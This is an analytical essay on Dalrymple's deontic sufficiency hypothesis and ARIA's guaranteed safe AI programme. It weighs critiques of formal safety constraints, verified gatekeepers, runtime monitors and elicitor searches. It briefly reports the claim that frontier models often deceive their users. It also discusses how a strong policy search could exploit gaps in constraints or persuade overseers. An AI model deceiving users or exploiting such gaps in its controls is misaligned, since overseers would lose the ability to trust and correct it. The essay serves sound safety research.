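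Suppose the specification for a firewall is that no message from an unapproved sender may reach a power station. A firewall that blocks every message would provably satisfy it. Engineers can add a requirement that every message from an approved sender gets through. But the firewall would then also let through messages from an attacker who has stolen an approved sender's credentials, because anyone with those credentials counts as approved under the specification.

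Better proof search helps with the feasibility half of the hypothesis, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from people's judgement of sufficiency. To support that judgement, Ammann's programme includes tools for drawing out what stakeholders want, exposing hidden assumptions and finding edge cases. Other tools would monitor a running system to check that observations still fit the world model.

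She also continues the work on deliberation, aiming for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This goal sounds more like CEV than a minimal list of prohibitions, although it applies to one system at a time. It suggests that even a narrow specification may require more knowledge of people's values than the word "constraint" implies.

### What people have built

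The best practical evidence Ammann cites comes from HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that predates the ARIA programme. Formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These tests show that people can write security specifications that hold up against skilled opponents. However, engineers can state the intended behaviour of this kind of software fairly precisely, and Ammann notes that the effort required for proofs has historically scaled badly with the size of the system.

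A team called SAILS in ARIA's programme has studied supply chains for medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. The interviews and models are useful for writing specifications, but they do not show that an AI controller can satisfy one.

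The OAA itself has progressed more slowly than planned. The 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie sets out a four-stage roadmap. Early research projects were planned for the third quarter of 2023, followed by projects inside AI companies, a collective commitment by those companies by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium by 2029. One early project was a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* with an infra-Bayesian world model, which researchers would then adapt to smart electricity grids.

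One of the explainer's two authors reviewed this roadmap around the end of 2024 and found the first stage largely unfinished. Mathematicians at ARIA were working on the modelling language, and language models could already do some of the planned translation into formal models. But nobody had built the *Super Mario* prototype, and the reviewer knew of no other public prototype. The reviewer called this lack the main obstacle to recommending such agendas to policymakers, and thought the plan would probably not be ready in time. Dalrymple had done much better politically, having secured ARIA's funding and published a manifesto with famous co-authors. That success is only weak evidence for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because researchers can endorse guaranteed safe AI without accepting the hypothesis.

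A second reviewer thought the project should have started with minimal prototypes that tested the most doubtful assumptions, and expected them to fail. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism for six months under Vanessa Kosoy could not guess what the *Super Mario* project meant, and reported that Kosoy could not either. Another commenter later pointed to an ARIA funding call for a demonstration of the gatekeeper approach in a video game, though the call does not include any results.

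The *Super Mario* prototype would mainly have tested the world model and the checking. None of the roadmap's first-stage projects was designed to test whether a set of constraints is sufficient, so the conjecture would have remained almost untested even if the first stage had gone to plan. On sufficiency, the explainer repeats Dalrymple's ideas about boundaries and recommends more discussion.

### Dalrymple's later view

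When he proposed the hypothesis, Dalrymple feared that nobody would find a way to trust AI systems as moral agents in time, but he has since become much more optimistic. In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier language models grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely reflecting human values. He thinks the most efficient way to gain strategic ability turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He writes that this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

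Davidad takes the idea further in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation with tutor vals from his final months as director. He expects the default course of AI development to produce systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, but he still puts the risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable. In 2022 he wanted people to state the crucial constraints in a formal language. He now thinks natural language is the best way for people to tell language models how to behave, and prefers it to writing reward specifications directly.

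Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to check, because he relies heavily on his own long experience of talking to models and says that existing benchmarks do not capture their moral understanding well. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the *Dialogue*, replies that Claude Opus often deceives users and that neither people nor models have discovered a general concept of the good. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models have fooled Dalrymple or technical alignment is basically solved, but he later accepted that this was not a fair summary of Dalrymple's position. Dalrymple's view lies between the two, since he says that models do not reliably act on what they have understood and often try to deceive their users.

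He therefore still wants formal verification, but for a different purpose. In the conversation with tutor vals, he says that it can help remove the remaining fabrications and deceptions from AI systems' work, and that aligned AI could use it to rebuild critical software before attackers exploit the flaws. He no longer sees much hope in international governance, and expects many superintelligent agents to coexist, some good and some dangerous. He does not mention the deontic sufficiency hypothesis in that conversation.

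His change of mind bears more on whether the hypothesis is needed than on whether it is true. There is less reason to look for constraints that work without specifying most of human values if AI systems are becoming trustworthy moral agents, as he now believes, but the original reason remains if he is wrong. Models with a good grasp of human concepts could also help people write constraints and find the gaps in them, as the guaranteed safe AI paper suggests. But people would then have to rely on those models to point out what the constraints had missed, and Ammann still lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

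## Could such constraints rule out catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work?

Most written criticism of Dalrymple's plan concerns the world model, the proofs or the politics. Fewer people have objected to the constraints themselves, mostly in comment threads, but better science and faster proof search would not resolve their objections.

### Persuasion that leaves people insane

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* described a catastrophe in which AI-powered "memetic warfare" leaves everyone effectively insane. A constraint against this has to separate arguments that mislead people from arguments that correct them. The commenter thought nobody could do that without first specifying human values or settling what counts as good philosophical reasoning. If so, writing this one constraint would require solving most of the problem that a short list of constraints was meant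 to avoid.

Dalrymple replied that a superintelligence would have no opportunity to persuade its overseers of anything, because the only argument they would accept from it is a proof that its proposed policy meets the specification within the world model. Such a proof contains no claims about what is good. People would settle questions about what is good earlier, while drafting the specification, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans.

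This protects the overseers, but the policy could still influence everyone else after deployment. To prevent this, Dalrymple relied on two of his conditions against power-seeking: a penalty for diverging from the status quo and a world model that is largely agnostic about human behaviour. He conceded that if someone swapped in a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language, the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. He classed this as misuse, which he would prevent by controlling access to large amounts of computing power.

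The commenter then asked for a definition of divergence that would allow the side effects of useful actions but still forbid propaganda. Another participant suggested that the system might not need propaganda, since the plan already assumes global agreement, but admitted that this did not directly answer the question. Nobody in the thread offered a definition.

A model that is "agnostic" about how people behave could treat the AI's messages in two ways. In the first, people might do anything, but nothing the AI says affects what they do. The search then gains nothing by producing propaganda, but the penalty also doesn't count any propaganda that the policy produces by accident. In the second, any message might cause any reaction, so the worst case counts heavily against almost every message. Dalrymple's argument needs the second version, which comes close to banning the AI from talking to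 people.

He suggested such a ban while discussing advertising in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. To enforce it, human-level supervisory AIs, kept in isolation, would reject any action that they could read as a message with real content. This is probably his best answer, because it needs no theory of good reasoning. But it would also stop the system from teaching, advising a doctor or warning a city of an attack, and it would do nothing about persuasive systems that other people run.

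An AI can also influence people without sending them messages. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the approach, asked how anyone would specify that an AI system won't exploit human psychology. One proposal is to let the system affect people's minds only by achieving its agreed goals in the world. A critic objected that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, for instance through its choice among many equally good ways to reach a goal. Banning messages narrows the problem a good deal, but the commenter's question still applies to the influence that remains.

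### Lists with gaps

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explainer doubted that rules could produce behaviour people would approve of, and suggested that language models, prompted to act as a "benevolent steward of the civilisation", could propose starting policies for the search. Dalrymple liked the idea but still wanted "deontic guardrails that seem good enough to avoid catastrophe". This reply is fair because the hypothesis is about safety, not about whether people would approve of the AI's behaviour.

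Some critics go further and deny that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. In one of their examples, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) suggested a faster way this could happen, in which the AI blocks out the sun.

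These cases show that respect for boundaries is not enough, which Dalrymple had already accepted when he added positive goals such as food and a habitable atmosphere, but they do not refute the hypothesis. A single rule that everyone must keep access to adequate food would forbid both the abandoned economy and the darkened sky, along with many disasters that nobody has listed. The 80-decibel limit works the same way. It covers every possible piece of music because all damage from loud music depends on one measurable quantity. A finite list of rules could be enough if every existential catastrophe also has to involve at least one of a manageable number of such quantities. Extinction would plausibly involve food, air or bodily injury. Nobody, including the critics, has shown whether such a set can be complete.

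Losses that leave people alive fit this pattern less well. In the discussion of boundaries, a commenter imagined an enemy who hurts Steve by creating minds he would care about and tormenting them in secret. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, and he has as much to eat as before. A rule against this kind of harm has to say which created minds matter.

### Alive but not safe

Dalrymple's Q implies "don't kill everyone", but existential safety requires much more than that. A commenter on *Safety First* (2024), a short post about the hypothesis, guessed that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in a zoo would run to a few hundred pages at most, and that much of it would apply to humans. This guess gives some support for a compact list of constraints. But the manual would allow people to be kept permanently as well-treated zoo animals, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

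*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. As AI takes over that participation, people could gradually and irreversibly lose their influence without any system seizing power. The paper does not apply this to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, but the constraints proposed so far would do little to prevent it. Suppose companies replace their workers, governments live on taxes from AI firms, and everyone receives a comfortable income. Nobody has violated a boundary, the night watchman's resource baseline is intact, and people have suffered no new injuries compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

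Under ARIA's example formula, a policy that made family life steadily less attractive could shrink the population towards zero and still pass, because people who are never born can't suffer harm. A policy that led to more births would be less likely to pass, since any injury to the additional people would count as new harm.

Short deadlines give limited protection against losses that accumulate over many runs. Suppose that a specification lets human control over important decisions fall by no more than 1% of its current level in each weekly run. If every run uses its full allowance, people keep about 59% of their original control after a year and about 7% after five. Comparing each run with a fixed starting point would be a simple way to stop this drift, but someone would still have to define control over important decisions well enough for a checker to measure it, and that definition would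 draw on a good deal of political philosophy. Dalrymple's penalty for divergence from a world without powerful AI might penalize disempowerment too, but it would also penalize any large benefit.

### Postponing the hardest questions

Another commenter on Dalrymple's list asked about a future in which self-replicating machines take everything apart, record how the world was, and use the recordings in an enormous calculation. Depending on the moral worth of the computations, this could be the end of humanity or people moving happily into a simulated world. A specification must either forbid all such futures, which gives up a great deal of possible value, or permit them, which allows many catastrophes.

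The commenter also suggested forbidding such futures only temporarily, since people can wait for simulated worlds. But an unfriendly AI could wait for the ban to end, so the protective system would have to block every powerful AI that human experts had not approved, perhaps with a cryptographic key. A reply confirmed that this was the plan.

This reply handles the original puzzle well, because a temporary ban on dismantling the Earth would sacrifice almost nothing and can be written without settling what makes a computation valuable. But it shifts much of the difficulty to the protective system, which must stop unapproved AI systems from exerting what the commenter called "excess optimization" on people while still allowing experiments. "Excess optimization" also needs a definition, and the experts who hold the keys become the obvious targets for persuasion.

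### What would a safe robot factory have to satisfy?

The objections so far concern sufficiency. The most concrete challenge to feasibility comes from a sceptical review of Kolly and Segerie's explainer. The reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could use Dalrymple's method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and thought that AI would have to do at least that much to be useful.

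The review lists three core disagreements: whether a good enough world model is possible within realistic limits on computation, whether anyone could prove the relevant properties, and whether governments and companies would pay the cost. Deontic sufficiency is not among them, so the review covers the constraints less than it might appear to. Suitable constraints are fairly easy to write for the factory, because industrial safety rules already limit collisions, fires and toxic releases.

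Constraints become difficult to write once a product leaves the factory. The reviewer also asked how the plan would handle household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and objects that AI systems design for others to manufacture. A robot that passes every test in the factory can later carry a weapon or help build a second, unregulated factory. A specification that covers every later use has to account for the whole world again. A specification that only limits the robot's properties when it leaves the factory, such as its strength and operating life, is easy to state but leaves many misuses possible.

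An agnostic model of human behaviour makes this harder. If people might do anything, they might start a nuclear war whatever the AI system does, and no policy could guarantee peace unless the system had the power to stop them. Modellers could exclude such behaviour, but that would require the kind of prediction about people that Dalrymple hoped to avoid. They could instead count only the harm that the system adds. A policy could then satisfy the constraints, but the system would no longer be required to protect people from other harm.

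Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the same difficulty for machines that synthesise DNA. The essay is mostly about modelling and measurement, but Dickson also points out that a proof of low risk requires a full specification of "harm". A sequence could do harm as the genome of a new virus or as an insertion into a human cell, for example. Misinformation may be impossible to define, since true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when presented out of context.

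One commenter complained that Dickson had criticised a more ambitious goal than the actual one. The proposals included a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a rule is easy to write and check, but it doesn't cover a virus that nobody has put on the list. A stricter machine could make only approved sequences. The hypothesis needs this sort of constraint, because it would block new viruses without any definition of harm, provided that nobody could join approved fragments into something dangerous. But it would also block new vaccines until someone approved them.

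Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can instead set an acceptable probability of harm, and Ammann makes the same point with the example of a proof that some component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. They are right about the proposal, but a 1% limit on misinformation still requires a definition of misinformation.

Ammann's defence of world models is more useful here because it shows that a model can be sound without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true and sufficient even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The same is true of conservative constraints such as the 80-decibel limit. A critic of her post called the idea that people could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Verified software such as seL4 is a counterexample, though its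 specification covers only how a program behaves, which is much narrower than what happens to a civilisation.

### Would a missing constraint show itself?

Dalrymple expects a flop rather than a catastrophe, and he is right about cases where a proof fails. He told one sceptic that the computed limits on a policy's behaviour might be too loose to justify confidence, in which case the policy "would not exit the box".

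Suppose that everyone forgot to require sunlight or food, and the best policy darkens the sky to cool its data centres. The proof would still succeed, because the policy satisfies every constraint on the list. Ammann's runtime monitor, which would switch to a more cautious policy if observations departed from the model, would not intervene, because the model had predicted the darkness.

The safeguard for this case is a group of AI systems, among the "elicitors" in Dalrymple's 2022 post, that search for objectionable trajectories that the current constraints allow. Each time people reject such a trajectory, they add a constraint that excludes it, and the systems search again within the smaller set. Dalrymple has said he feels strongly about having these automated attackers, and that several people should understand and sign off on the final list of constraints.

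The arrangement has an advantage over training an AI system on human approval. People's reactions to simulated futures serve only to reveal forgotten constraints. The policy earns no reward for their approval, so the search does not directly favor policies that make a bad future look good.

An elicitor still has to predict what people would reject. If it learns this from past judgements, it will be best at finding disasters that resemble familiar ones. It also can't show people anything that the world model leaves out, such as whether a simulated mind suffers, or anything that happens after the trajectory ends. If humanity lost power slowly, every scene that people have time to watch might still look prosperous.

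A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the policy search does not draw trajectories at random. If 300 independent random trajectories contain no disaster, we can be about 95% confident that disasters make up less than 1% of the trajectories from that source. But the policy search selects for the highest score, and it may settle on a kind of trajectory that the elicitors would almost never produce.

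The most serious weakness is that the search for policies may be superintelligent, whereas Dalrymple, in the exchange about persuasion, wanted only assistants no smarter than humans to help draft the specification. The critic who imagined Steve's enemy made a related point about boundaries, arguing that closing every gap humans can find is probably worthless against a clever AI that wants to hurt someone, as it would be for a box meant to contain such an AI. The comparison overstates the danger, because a policy search does not aim to hurt Steve, but strong optimisation can still find a gap. More capable elicitors would find more of the gaps, but they would also present vivid scenarios directly to the people writing the rules, which brings back the risk of persuasion that the weaker assistants were meant to avoid.

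People could also inspect simulations of the policy the search has chosen, which is easier than imagining every policy it might have chosen. Dalrymple's plan includes a review in which stakeholders see reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. But he expects a plan powerful enough to end the acute risk period to be too complex for people to check, which is why he wants them to check the specification. People would notice a darkened sky in a simulation, but they might miss a harm spread across a million reasonable-looking decisions.

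### Who may write the list, and who may block it?

The constraints also need authors. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would have. Dalrymple's 2023 list proposes to accept different specifications from all stakeholders and then look for a Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome x that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a baseline,

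∏ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ),

where uᵢ(x) is the value of the outcome to person i and dᵢ is the value to that person if bargaining fails. He takes the baseline from a random dictator, a person whom a lottery picks to choose for everybody.

A commenter objected that this would give power to fanatics who believe heretics deserve eternal torture. Suppose one person in 1,000 is such a fanatic, and an ordinary person's life is worth 10 under any other dictator but −1,000,000 under a fanatic with a superintelligence. The ordinary person's baseline is then about −990. Almost any deal would be better than that, so the fanatics could extract terrible concessions from everyone else.

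Dalrymple answered that the dictator chosen by lottery could pick only among Pareto improvements, meaning outcomes that leave nobody worse off than in a world with no superintelligence. Torture would leave its victims worse off than that, so the dictator could not choose it, and the objection fails in its original form.

The commenter replied with the example of two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff. Each finds it intolerable that an AI should exist and leave heretics unpunished, and each defines heresy so that between them they condemn everyone. Any outcome that improves anybody's life is then worse for Gregg or for Jeff, so no Pareto improvements remain. Two such people are enough, even in a population of billions. Simply leaving some people out of the calculation isn't safe either. If the only parties are Bob, who wants half of humanity punished, and Dave, who cares about the average quality of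 life, they can agree to make the heretics miserable and the other half much happier.

Nobody in the thread replies to this, but Dalrymple's texts suggest a partial answer. He asks for processes "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, which would allow some outcomes that disappoint Gregg. The 2022 post also leaves the final decision on deployment to a collective procedure such as a weighted majority vote, and Dalrymple has mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possible stakeholders. None of these gives every individual a veto. A short list of constraints could also protect the people whom Bob and Dave would sacrifice, if it applied before any bargaining began. But the bargaining formula can't determine which constraints belong on that list, so somebody would have to overrule Gregg and put the ban on torturing heretics beyond negotiation.
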